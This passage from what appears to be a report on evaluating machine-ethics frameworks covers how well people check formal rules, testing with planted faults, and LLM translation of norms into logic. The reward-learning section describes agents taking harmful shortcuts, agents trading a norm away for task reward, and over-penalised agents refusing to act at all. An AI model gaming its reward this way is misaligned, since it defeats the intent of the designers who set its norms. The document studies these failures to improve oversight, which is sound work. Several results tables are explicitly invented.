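The simplified listing gives no utility for people leaving the house, although the home's only intentions are that people leave and that the lamps are on. If leaving has a utility of zero, the home has no good intention and is not allowed to evacuate people, even at noon. The working model must therefore have given leaving a positive utility or included safety among the intentions. The listing also has no rule for what counts as danger in the house, but presumably a fire does.

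With those gaps filled, the home has four options when a fire starts at night.

| Option | Result | Total utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Nobody leaves | 0 | Forbidden, no good balance |
| Switch on the lamps only | Nobody leaves | −1 | Forbidden, no good balance |
| Evacuate in the dark | Nobody can see, so nobody leaves | 0 | Forbidden, no good balance |
| Switch on the lamps and evacuate | Everyone gets out | At least 9 | Forbidden, bad means |

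The last option fails because the lamps being on caused people to be safe. With the lamps off and no daylight, people can't see, so they don't leave the dangerous house and are not safe. Something worth −1 therefore caused something worth +10, and the ban on bad means applies. At noon, recalculating with the lamps off changes nothing, because people can see by daylight.

The listing contains a second fault, which Dennis and Fisher do not discuss. The home intends the lamps to be on, and their being on has a negative utility, so switching them on also breaks the ban on bad intentions. Read literally, the model never allows the home to switch on a lamp deliberately, whether or not there is a fire.

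### Why sign-off missed the fault

If the family that lives in the house read this model, they would agree that people should leave during a fire, that people need light to find their way out, that safety is worth far more than electricity, and that it is wrong to do harm as a means to good. They would have no reason to reject any line. The fault appears only when somebody applies the causal rules, the −1 and the ban on bad means together to a fire at night.

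Dennis and Fisher write that their own team had not fully grasped the conditions. They think a plain-language version would make sign-off easier, but that many people would still overlook the consequence, especially those without training in working out what a set of rules implies.

Dennis and Fisher check two kinds of property, and only the kind that tests the rules against a scenario catches the fault. A member of the family could have written "if there is a fire, the home evacuates" without understanding double effect. Ordinary people are much better able to approve a short list of such outcomes than to approve the model behind them, so an evaluator should ask which outcomes the responsible people approved, as well as which rules. For machines that learn their users' values while in service, Dennis and Fisher suggest rerunning standard scenarios and flagging any result that conflicts with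 ordinary ethics.

The repair they lean towards adds one line to the causal rules:

```
electricity_used := lights_on
```

The −1 moves to `electricity_used`, and the lamps being on becomes neutral. Everybody is still safe when the recalculation switches `electricity_used` off, so nothing bad is a means any longer. The home doesn't intend to use electricity either, so the ban on bad intentions no longer applies. The total is unchanged, and the home evacuates.

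The repair is weak because it changes the verdict only by dividing one event into two, while the same lamps use the same electricity. Dividing events also gets around the search robot's norm against using a harm as a means. If "the net is cut" is neutral and "the owner loses a net" is the harm, the robot may cut the net to free the diver. Most people would be glad of that result, but a designer could excuse nearly any harmful means in the same way. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A reviewer who reads only the five conditions will not see the decision that matters, which is the choice of which event gets the negative number.

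### How well people check formal rules

The smart home is one case, and its developers could have been unlucky. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports an experiment on how often people miss such faults. The researchers work at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). STL stands for signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with measurements and time limits. It can express rules such as "stay out of the reserve for the first 40 minutes".

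The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and researchers from formal-methods groups. Each saw a small grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red opponents, who never moved. Blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home without meeting red. Next to the grid was a set of rules for blue's movements, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy them, or invalid because some plan that satisfied them would lose.

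The rules came as raw formulas, English text with indented clauses, or decision trees. Participants first learned the notation and practised with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers paid them extra for correct answers.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%, which is higher than the participants' average.

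The errors were dangerous because participants tended to approve faulty rules. They were right significantly more often than wrong about valid rules, but wrong significantly more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For example, the search robot's rules could be to "reach the recovery point within 60 minutes" and "stay out of the reserve for the first 40 minutes". A reviewer who pictures a sensible route home would approve these rules, even though they allow the robot to cut through the reserve at minute 45.

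Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so their confidence was almost no help in spotting mistakes. The 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. They tended to score better than the others, though their scores varied widely.

Neither the format nor the length of the rules made a significant difference. Participants preferred the English text and found it easier, but did no better with it. A supplier's survey showing that customers like its plain-English display is therefore poor evidence that the customers understand the rules.

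Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal rules. Only three cited any research on people to support the claim, and none tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

The 45% figure may not apply to a real robot. The game was new to everyone, a wrong answer had no serious consequences, and most participants would never be asked to approve a robot's rules. Even experts in formal methods seldom check rules by hand in this way, and Siu and colleagues suggest that experience in auditing might help more. Real rules could also be harder to check, since those in the game were no longer than a paragraph, which Siu told MIT News was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The percentage will differ elsewhere, but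 the habit of approving is likely to matter in any review where people expect the rules to be sound.

Siu and colleagues summarise older experiments in which people also misread formal rules, written in a specification language called Z. In one, students taking a course on specification recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time, but interpreted logical implications correctly 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63%. In another, trained computer scientists relied on shortcuts from everyday language, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

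### Misconceptions about temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people read and write single formulas in linear temporal logic. The work began after two of them attended a talk on robot planning where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic and the audience did not spot it. They ran four rounds of surveys, three with students (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers who already knew the logic.

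In the later rounds, people translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a run, shown as a sequence of states, satisfied a formula. Translating English into formulas was by far the hardest.

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

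Students did better at judging runs. The researchers linked 64 of the 57 students' 513 answers, about one in eight, to a misconception. A person who can't write a rule correctly may therefore still be able to tell whether a particular run obeys it.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (□). For the search robot, the norm □(inside → ◇report) covers the whole mission, while inside → ◇report covers only the moment the mission starts. Because the robot starts outside the reserve, the shorter formula is true even if the robot enters an hour later and never reports. A careless English translation can hide the mistake by rendering both formulas as "if it is inside, it eventually reports".

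Students also commonly misunderstood "until". Half of the 57 students thought that "x until y" would still hold if y never happened, which is true of the weak form used in the search robot's permission norm but not of the ordinary operator. Others thought that x must stop when y begins. In English, "until" sometimes implies this and sometimes doesn't. Listeners who hear that a robot's motor runs until the robot reaches its destination assume that the motor then stops, but those who hear that a robot stays docked until its battery is full don't assume that it must leave at that instant.

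Writing rules in restricted English does not remove this problem. *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, by Henkel, Hauff and colleagues, examines sentences such as "if R holds, then S holds after 1 time unit", each of which has an exact translation into temporal logic. The computer uses that translation, but a human reader relies on intuition and could easily wonder whether S has to hold only at that moment or from then on.

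### Training, pictures and machine-written explanations since 2023

Siu's group tried training first. In a sequel also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge ten sets of rules in a similar game. One group simply answered. The other two first had to construct runs that obeyed the rules, either three winning runs to approve a set or one losing run to reject it. Software told one of these two groups when a run broke the rules.

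Building runs took nearly twice as long as simply answering and made no significant difference to accuracy. Those who only answered scored 62%, those who built runs without feedback 66%, and those who built them with feedback 67%. These scores are higher than the earlier 45%, but this task had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. People did about equally well on valid and invalid rules, so the earlier bias towards approval did not appear. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most real uses. They caution that one session may be too short for this kind of learning to show an effect.

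Without feedback, 34% of the runs that people built broke the rules they were supposed to obey. When the rules were faulty, people who rightly rejected them were less likely to have built a run that obeyed the rules than people who wrongly approved them, so some evidently reached the right verdict for a bad reason. One participant used the better method of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

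A free online tutor now makes longer practice easier to arrange. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes how it generates questions from known misconceptions and adapts to each learner's mistakes. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them incorrectly. A missing "always" was again the most common error. The tutor deliberately gives people more of the questions they find hard, so the error rate does not measure learning.

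There has been less research on improving diagrams. The decision trees in the 2023 experiment didn't help, and participants disagreed about whether they were the easiest or hardest format. *Improving Formal Methods Visualizations* (2025) presented early results from interviews about how people who use formal methods work with diagrams. There is more evidence that explaining a checker's output helps. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) found that engineers at the car-parts maker Bosch understood a counterexample (a run that breaks a property) better when it was explained than when they saw the checker's raw output. They warn that the result may not apply beyond automotive engineers at Bosch.

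Language models can now explain formulas on demand. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret formulas with and without such explanations, then revised their instructions to the model based on the results. Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, then tested a more structured tool in a pilot and a classroom study. Such explanations help people read formulas, but they could make mistakes harder to spot if the model describes what the rule was probably meant to do, as fluent writers tend to do when a formula is nearly right.

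Models can also write the rules, leaving people to check them. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the best specifications from several models passed a strict test on 36% of programming problems, compared with 30.5% for specifications written by people. Models and people succeeded on largely different problems. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that models still don't reliably capture the intended requirement and have trouble telling a specification that fits the requirement from one that merely fits a faulty program. Both papers concern ordinary software, and newer models will probably do better. But the trouble with faulty programs is a good reason not to let a model derive a robot's norms from the robot's existing code, because the norms could then reproduce the code's bugs.

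The most promising development is to have people judge examples, which is easier than reading formal rules. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this called PICK. A person describes a rule in English, and a language model proposes several formal versions. PICK finds runs that one version allows and another forbids, and the person says whether each run should be allowed. It discards versions that conflict with the person's answers until one or none remains. If none remains, it reports that no version matches.

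*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study whose participants knew almost no temporal logic. They needed a median of 8 judgements to choose among three versions, 10 to choose among seven, and 13 to choose among nine. Across several experiments, this approach did significantly better than showing people the formulas. It also follows the 2023 study's suggestion that people might do better choosing among several specifications than approving a single one.

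At ten judgements per norm, a list of 40 norms would need 400 judgements, which is a few hours' work for an officer. The method won't reveal a gap that every version shares, such as a missing deadline, because no run separates the versions. It also needs a language in which a program can calculate what one rule allows and another forbids, and can quickly produce examples. Temporal logic and small mission graphs qualify. The deontic cognitive event calculus is undecidable, so it cannot support the method in general, and in this respect greater expressiveness reduces intelligibility as well as provability.

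*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes similar work on learning rules from examples. A teacher labels runs and answers questions in ordinary language, and a program works out the formula. A study with human users is still to come.

### A test with planted faults

None of these experiments compared a mission graph with an answer set program, or either one with a page of rules for a language model. A buyer who wants to know which framework people can check will have to test the frameworks by planting known faults in the rules and counting how many the reviewers find.

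The reviewers should be the people who will sign off on, build or investigate the system, not the framework's developers, who know it too well. Twelve is a reasonable number for a first test. Reviewers who have to read temporal logic can begin with Brown University's *LTL Instrument*, a ready-made questionnaire with 11 questions on matching runs to formulas, 6 on describing formulas in English and 5 on writing them.

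The team then makes faulty copies of some of the norms it believes are correct. The faults should resemble mistakes people really make. Prasad and colleagues' tutor has a list of mutation rules for this purpose, each linked to a known misconception, and the search robot suggests more.

| Fault | Planted version | Situation that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | inside → ◇report | The robot starts outside, then drifts in |
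| Wrong kind of "until" | The strong form in the permission norm | The officer never answers |
| "And" for "or" | At least 1,000 m from the lane and 20 m deep | The robot is 30 m deep under the lane |
| Missing exception | Never enter the reserve | A diver is in trouble inside it |
| Trigger that never occurs | Report if satellite positioning shows an entry | The robot enters under water, where it has no signal |
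| Harm as a means | −1 on having the lamps on | A fire at night |

Testing can easily miss the fault with the trigger. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) explains that a rule of the form "whenever there is a request, a grant follows" is true of any run in which nobody makes a request. The robot could therefore satisfy the reporting rule in a hundred trial missions without ever having to report anything.

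The test should include the smart-home fault because each of its lines is acceptable on its own. Reviewers need to see the complete set of rules for at least some cases, or the test will include only faults visible in a single sentence. Before using a planted fault, the team should confirm, preferably with a checker, that it changes the behaviour in some situation. Some edits to a formula leave its meaning the same, and a reviewer who approves one of those has made no mistake.

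Each reviewer sees a mixture of correct and faulty rules without knowing how many are faulty. For every case, the evaluator asks four things in this order:

1. What will the machine do in this situation? The evaluator describes a specific situation and compares the answer with a simulation or a checker's result.
2. Would you approve these rules?
3. How confident are you, from 50% (a guess) to 100%?
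4. If you would reject them, what is an example of the rules going wrong?

Reviewers make their prediction before they are asked for approval, because that request may make them more inclined to approve. Asking for an example at the end separates reviewers who found the fault from those who only suspected one. To compare two frameworks, the team writes the same norms and faults in both and gives each framework to different reviewers, since anyone who has found a fault once will recognise it in the other notation.

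The results below are invented. They cover three frameworks, with 12 reviewers for each. Every reviewer judged ten correct and ten faulty sets of rules, making 120 judgements of each kind per framework.

| | Framework A | Framework B | Framework C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules approved | 108 (90%) | 78 (65%) | 102 (85%) |
| Faulty rules rejected | 36 (30%) | 66 (55%) | 72 (60%) |
| All judgements correct | 60% | 60% | 72.5% |
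| Average confidence when right | 88% | 70% | 80% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 87% | 68% | 62% |

A and B have the same overall accuracy, but reviewers of A accepted 70% of the faulty rules and reviewers of B accepted 45%. Reviewers of B also rejected 35% of the correct rules, compared with 10% for A. The gap between the share of faulty rules rejected and the share of correct rules rejected is 20 points for both, so reviewers of B were more suspicious but did not understand the rules any better. For C the gap is 45 points, which reflects a real difference in how well people could tell faulty rules from correct ones. Overall accuracy alone would have hidden the difference between A and B, and the detection rate without the false alarms would have made B look nearly as good as C.

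Reviewers' confidence matters because it can help a team decide which approvals to check again. With C, the team could send low-confidence approvals to a second reader and expect to find more of the mistakes there. This would not help with A, because its reviewers were as confident in their mistakes as in their correct answers.

A second reviewer also helps less than if the two missed faults independently, because reviewers tend to share misconceptions, as half of the students did with "until", and may miss the same fault. If their misses were independent, two reviewers who each catch 60% of faults would together catch 84%. For a better estimate, the evaluator can use the same data to find the share of faults that both reviewers missed in each of the 66 pairs among the twelve reviewers.

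Small samples give imprecise detection rates. A reviewer who catches six faults out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, at 95% confidence. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%, but the real uncertainty is greater because the judgements come from a few people and a few faults. The evaluator should also report each type of fault separately, because reviewers could find every wrong number, miss every harmful means and still have a respectable average.

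Prasad and colleagues released their anonymised study data and working copies of the study's interfaces alongside PICK, so teams do not have to build their own tests entirely from scratch.

Investigators need a different version of the test. The evaluator runs the machine in a simulator with one planted fault, then gives the investigator the log, the rules and the bad outcome. The investigator has to name the rule responsible, or say that the rules were correct and a sensor failed. Some of the planted faults should be sensor failures, because otherwise an investigator who always blamed the rules could get full marks.

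## Testing usability: what it takes to build and maintain a system

To compare frameworks for intelligibility, a team has to write the same norms in each. If the developers log that work, the team also has most of what it needs to judge usability. The 2022 criterion is that developers can use a framework easily, but it doesn't define "easily".

### What to record

The test developers should resemble the people who will build the real system and should not have helped create the framework. Each gets the norms in English and logs the hours spent learning the framework's language, encoding the norms and diagnosing failures. The evaluator then counts the lines of code, the faults that turn up later and the platforms on which the same rules run. Finally, the evaluator changes one norm, for example by making the officer's permission lapse after an hour, and times the work until the new version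 passes its checks.

The figures below are invented, for a list of 40 norms.

| | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 hours | 30 hours |
| Writing the norms | 16 hours | 20 hours |
| Lines | 400 | 150 |
| Faults found later | 6 | 5 |
| Platforms | 3 | 1 |
| Changing one norm, with checks | 5 hours | 2 hours |

A takes 20 hours to set up and B takes 50, but each later change takes three hours longer in A, so the total hours are equal after ten changes. If a norm changes every month, B takes less time overall within a year. B's program is also much shorter, although it took longer to write, so line counts are a poor substitute for measuring hours.

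Few real figures are available to compare with these. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) reports that a group including a lawyer, an ethicist, a philosopher and several engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems, among them a care robot and a monitor for drivers' attention. The rules were in SLEEC, a small language for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. The work took about 140 hours, including the analysis, or 36 minutes a rule. At that rate, 40 norms would take 24 hours. Encoding law is slow too. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) put an experienced coder's output at four or five pages a day.

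Some of this time depends on the editing software rather than the language. Eight people from different professions told Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, that they had been slowed down because the tool didn't point out typing errors or undefined terms, so they had to guess what was wrong. The researchers added these checks and automatic completion, and cut irrelevant details from the tool's reports. In a trial with four people, the average time to repair a conflict between rules fell by about 40%, and the time to close a gap in the rules by about half. The sample is very small, but a buyer should still test a framework with the editor its developers will use.

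### The naval tools

By line count, the naval group's framework looks very easy to use. The orders for the five-goal mission take 28 lines of Prolog, fewer than six per goal. The engine takes 14 lines, five of which only handle communication with a human tester.

These counts leave out the software that searches an area or recognises a shipping lane, because the mission graph only names those tasks. A fair comparison has to separate the rules from the rest of the software in the same way for every framework.

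The counts also leave out the work of fitting the program into a vehicle. Phoenix's control computer could not run Prolog, so the group installed a second computer and connected the two by cable. Calling C functions from Prolog was also awkward. For Aries, the group used a single computer and wrote its own program for stepping through missions.

The group addresses the problem of platforms with the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format for missions. Brutzman and colleagues wrote translators from it into Java, Lisp and Prolog, as well as web pages, maps and three-dimensional scenes, so developers can generate a runnable program and a commander's display from the same file. Each translator could contain mistakes, so a team should run the same mission in two of the languages and compare the results. The project has a public repository, the Naval Postgraduate School's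 *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots*, and a buyer could start by timing how long its own developers take to get an example mission running.

### Missing facts and duplicate names in OWL

The group's reasoner inferred things that nobody had entered, or treated two named things as one, because of two features of OWL that most programmers don't expect. Under OWL's open-world assumption, a fact that nobody has stated may still be true. OWL also lacks a unique-names assumption, so two names may refer to the same thing.

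Suppose the coastguard requires exactly one officer to approve each search by the robot. In description logic, a developer writes:

```
Search ⊑ =1 approvedBy
Search(search12)
```

The first line means that every search has exactly one approver, and the second that search12 is a search. Nobody has entered an approver, but the reasoner reports no error. It infers that somebody approved the search and that the name is simply unknown. Now suppose a clerk enters two approvers:

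```
approvedBy(search12, lee)
approvedBy(search12, okafor)
```

The reasoner again reports no error and infers that Lee and Okafor are the same person. The developer can fix this by stating that the two are different, and the reasoner then finds a contradiction. The missing approver is harder to catch because somebody would have to state that nobody approved search12, and a person who has forgotten the entry won't do that.

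Both assumptions make sense on the web, for which OWL was designed, because no website holds every fact and the same person often appears under several names. They are a poor fit for a mission plan, which should be complete before launch.

In SHACL, the developer can write the rule as a count:

```
[ sh:path :approvedBy ; sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ]
```

A SHACL checker counts the entries for each search and reports an error if there are none or two. It mainly checks the data that people have entered, and would not normally infer, as an OWL reasoner can, that a vehicle can detect ships because it carries a particular sonar. A team that wants both may have to maintain definitions in both languages.

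An evaluator can test any framework for this problem in a few minutes by deleting one required fact from a correct mission, duplicating another, and checking whether the tools report either error.

### The cost of changing one norm

Changing a number in one rule can break another rule. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a care robot whose rules are written in SLEEC. If the smoke alarm sounds, the robot has two minutes to call the emergency services. If it finds somebody lying on the floor, it has four minutes to make the call, but if that person doesn't agree, it must hold off calling for four minutes.

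Suppose a person falls at noon and refuses help, so the robot must not call anyone until 12:04. If the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, and it can't obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict because no alarm after the fall can require a call before 12:02. But it also lets the robot call against the person's wishes after one minute when there is no fire. An exception for fires would remove the conflict and keep the longer ban. Whoever approved the rule about falls should choose between these repairs, so the work of changing a rule includes that person's time.

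In the 2024 study, a checker found 20 such conflicts after the participants had reviewed their rules by hand. It also found 38 cases in which the rules failed to prevent a harm. The check took less than a minute for each system, but the repairs required discussion. Of the repairs, 60% added a rule and 10% removed one, so rule sets tend to grow as people correct them. A team should time a change on the full list of norms, because timing it on six norms will underestimate the work.

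### Why few robotics developers use formal methods

Developers may not adopt a framework even if it looks usable in a trial. *Towards making formal methods normal* (2020) informally estimated that far fewer than 1% of all software developers used formal verification. In robotics, *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2019) found that people saw formal methods as a complicated extra step that prolonged development without adding value to the product. A lack of suitable tools made this worse. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) found few methods that also produced code a robot could run, and it was often unclear how that code related to the model. Having to write the rules once for the checker and again for the robot gives developers good reason to skip the checker.

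More recent evidence shows more interest but many of the same obstacles. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), 34 of 41 participants at Bosch thought formal methods were at least probably usable in real development. They complained that the methods didn't scale, were hard to understand and were not yet "plug and play". *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025) reports interviews with 30 people who prove programs correct with software assistance. They also mentioned the expertise required, the need to maintain proofs and their lack of control over the automated parts. The work of changing a norm therefore includes proof maintenance, since existing proofs may need repair whenever the rules change.

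These surveys probably give too favorable a picture of formal methods, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. For *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), researchers sent 1,032 emails and posted on a forum for users of ROS, a widely used set of robot software, and received 55 answers.

Developers also have no accepted standard language for missions, according to *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026), which compares state machines with three other notations. Many manufacturers use their own graphical languages, which makes it hard to move a mission to another make of robot. State machines remain the usual choice in robotics, which helps the naval framework because many developers already know them. But the researchers found that state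 machines offer limited support for tasks done by people, and the search robot's permission norm depends on such a task.

### Translating plain language into logic

Language models could remove much of the need for expertise by translating English rules into logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents and asked for each translation five times. The models got between 63% and 83% right on the first attempt. The newest models do better on some tasks. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two of the newest models on three sets of sentences.

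| Sentences | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Robot errands, such as visiting places and moving objects | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Complex nested rules | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% |

Even at 97.2% accuracy, a team would need to check the translations. If errors were independent, the chance of translating all 40 of the search robot's norms correctly would be 0.972⁴⁰, or about 32%.

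Schön and colleagues also built a small translator that runs on a robot. It picks from fixed options instead of writing text, so its formulas always have valid syntax. It scored 95.4% on the rover commands and took about a second on a cheap single-board computer. This would help a robot that receives new orders while out of contact with the cloud. The search robot's norms are written on shore, so its team can use the larger models.

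Invalid syntax is rarely the problem. Newcomb and Ochoa counted the errors in the wrong translations, some of which contained several. The examples here are for the search robot.

| Error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the rule missing | 32 | "Leave and report" becomes "leave" |
| Badly defined condition | 29 | One symbol stands for "inside and not yet reported" |
| Formula can be true when the rule is broken | 23 | An exception that forbids nothing |
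| Missing temporal operator | 18 | No "always" |
| Invalid syntax | 2 | An unmatched bracket |

A translation can easily leave out what an exception forbids. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were right. The equivalent for the search robot is "the robot may surface except in a shipping lane or near divers". A model might translate this as □((¬lane ∧ ¬divers) → may_surface), which covers only the places where surfacing is allowed. In a shipping lane the left side is false, so the formula holds whether or not the robot may surface. The rule also needs □((lane ∨ divers) → ¬may_surface).

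Other errors come from the wording of the English. *ReasonSTL* (2026) examined 75 wrong translations by GPT-5.4 into signal temporal logic. In 40% of them, the model had invented an operator, often by reading "drops below" as an event when the rule meant a condition. A rule triggered by dropping below 20 m might never apply to a robot that starts its mission at 15 m, because the robot is already below 20 m. About 35% had errors in numbers or units, which ordinary software can prevent by doing the conversions.

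Some sentences have more than one correct translation. "The operator and the officer can stop the robot" could mean that either can do it alone or that they must act together. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy of 85–88% on sentences with one reading and a sharp drop on ambiguous ones, where models often gave only one of the two readings. A translator that returned both would be more useful, because the team could then ask the officer which one they meant.

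When language models translate rules into deontic logic, they identify the type of norm more easily than its conditions. Horner and colleagues had several models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code. Every label of obligation, permission or prohibition was correct, but no method reproduced more than 69% of the experts' complete rules. A team that needs only the labels may not need a language model. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a simple statistical classifier based mainly on word counts correctly classified 90.3% of 443 institutional rules, compared with 86.9% for a small language model.

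### Who checks the translation

Automatic translation makes a formal language easier to use because people only have to check that each formula matches the original rule, and they make about twice as many mistakes when writing temporal logic as when reading it. But they can still miss errors, because the translator gives them a plausible formula with a fluent explanation, and people tend to approve rules that look sensible.

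Software can do only part of the checking. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that parsers catch syntax errors but not errors of meaning. Using another language model as the judge is risky. In the study of strategic specifications, the strongest commercial models were the worst judges because they rejected too many correct translations. Taking the most common answer from several models fails when they make the same mistake, as they did with the manual override, where 83% of attempts were wrong.

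Comparing a translation with an expert's version has limits too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same parts of a copyright law. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, the figure rose to between 26% and 53%. A team should therefore settle its terms, such as "inside" and "report", before anyone starts translating. Newcomb and Ochoa likewise suggest giving the model a vocabulary in advance. This may not be enough, because models often used terms in the wrong places when Horner's group gave them a list from earlier rules.

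Translation also complicates later changes. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, but two of its translations of the same requirement had the same form only 37% of the time. This was partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. If an officer changes one word and the team translates the rule again, the new formula may look completely different. The reviewer should use a program to find situations where the two formulas disagree, and confirm that the officer wanted those differences.

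A team should count all this checking as part of the time it takes to write the norms. Suppose a norm takes 36 minutes to write by hand and 25 minutes to check after a model has translated it. Translation saves about 7 hours over 40 norms. Skipping the checks would save almost 17 hours more, so a manager with a deadline will be tempted to skip them.

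## Comparing rule-based frameworks with learned ones

A rule-based framework needs every norm written in a formal language, and people then have to check each formula. A team can avoid writing formulas by training a robot with rewards or by giving a language model the rules in plain English. People will still ask what the robot will never do, and the answer depends on whether the designers put the norms in the reward, in a limit on the whole plan, in a filter on single actions, or in a language model's instructions.

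### Norms in the reward

Training pushes a robot towards whatever earns reward, including harmful shortcuts that the designer forgot to penalise. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) proposed an early remedy called ethics shaping, which assumes that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing. The designer collects records of people's everyday behaviour, not necessarily on the robot's task, and estimates how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. The robot loses reward when it favours an action that people almost never take, and gains reward for taking an action that it neglects but people nearly always take. The adjustment grows with the gap between the robot's behaviour and people's.

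In one of three simulated tests of ethics shaping, a robot had to fetch milk from the far corner of a room, a grid of 10 by 10 squares. There were 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. The robot received a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for each step before that, so all 48,620 shortest routes earned the same reward, even if they ran over babies. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies and comfort the crying ones. It comforted more of them than the simulated people in the data did, because it learned a whole route while they reacted only to babies beside them.

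These people were random walkers that Wu and Lin had programmed to treat babies properly 95% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can recover norms from data in which people already follow them, but real records would include bad habits too. Rare actions can also be right. Nearly every boat that passes the marine reserve stays out, so unless the records include enough rescues, ethics shaping could penalise the search robot for going in to save a diver.

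A more basic problem is that the ethical adjustment and the task reward are added together, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a norm. In an invented example, the search robot earns 100 points for reaching its next search area and loses a point for every minute of travel. Crossing the reserve takes 20 minutes and going round it takes 70.

| Penalty for entering | Score for crossing | Score for going round | Best action |
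|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 30 | Cross |
| 40 | 40 | 30 | Cross |
| 60 | 20 | 30 | Go round |

Crossing saves the robot 50 minutes, so it obeys the norm only if the penalty is more than 50. With a penalty of 60, it obeys until a strong tide lengthens the detour to 95 minutes. Going round then scores 5 and crossing still scores 20, so the robot crosses even though the norm has not changed.

Setting the penalty at a million points works if the robot can be certain of staying out. But if there is a one in a thousand chance on every trip that a current will carry it in, the expected penalty is 1,000 points. That is far more than the robot can earn, so its best choice is never to leave harbour. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes the same result for a self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly above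 everything else. If the risk is zero in the garage and slightly higher on the road, the car stays parked.

Adding ethics after training doesn't remove the trade-off. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes a way to blend the probabilities from an agent's trained task policy with those from a classifier of ethical behaviour while the agent is running. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the classifier's share. This makes the method easier to use, because the agent doesn't need retraining. But if the task policy gives crossing the reserve a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.05, an equal blend gives it 0.475. Only a weight of 1 removes the task policy's influence, and then nothing directs the robot towards its task.

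### Norms as a limit on the plan

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, took the norms out of the reward. Their method is a constrained decision process, so the designers need to know the probabilities beforehand. A policy π assigns an action to every state. The program solves:

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

V(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and ρ(π) is a moral principle that each policy either satisfies or violates. If the principle forbids crossing the reserve, the program discards every policy that crosses it before comparing rewards, whether the detour takes 95 minutes or 500.

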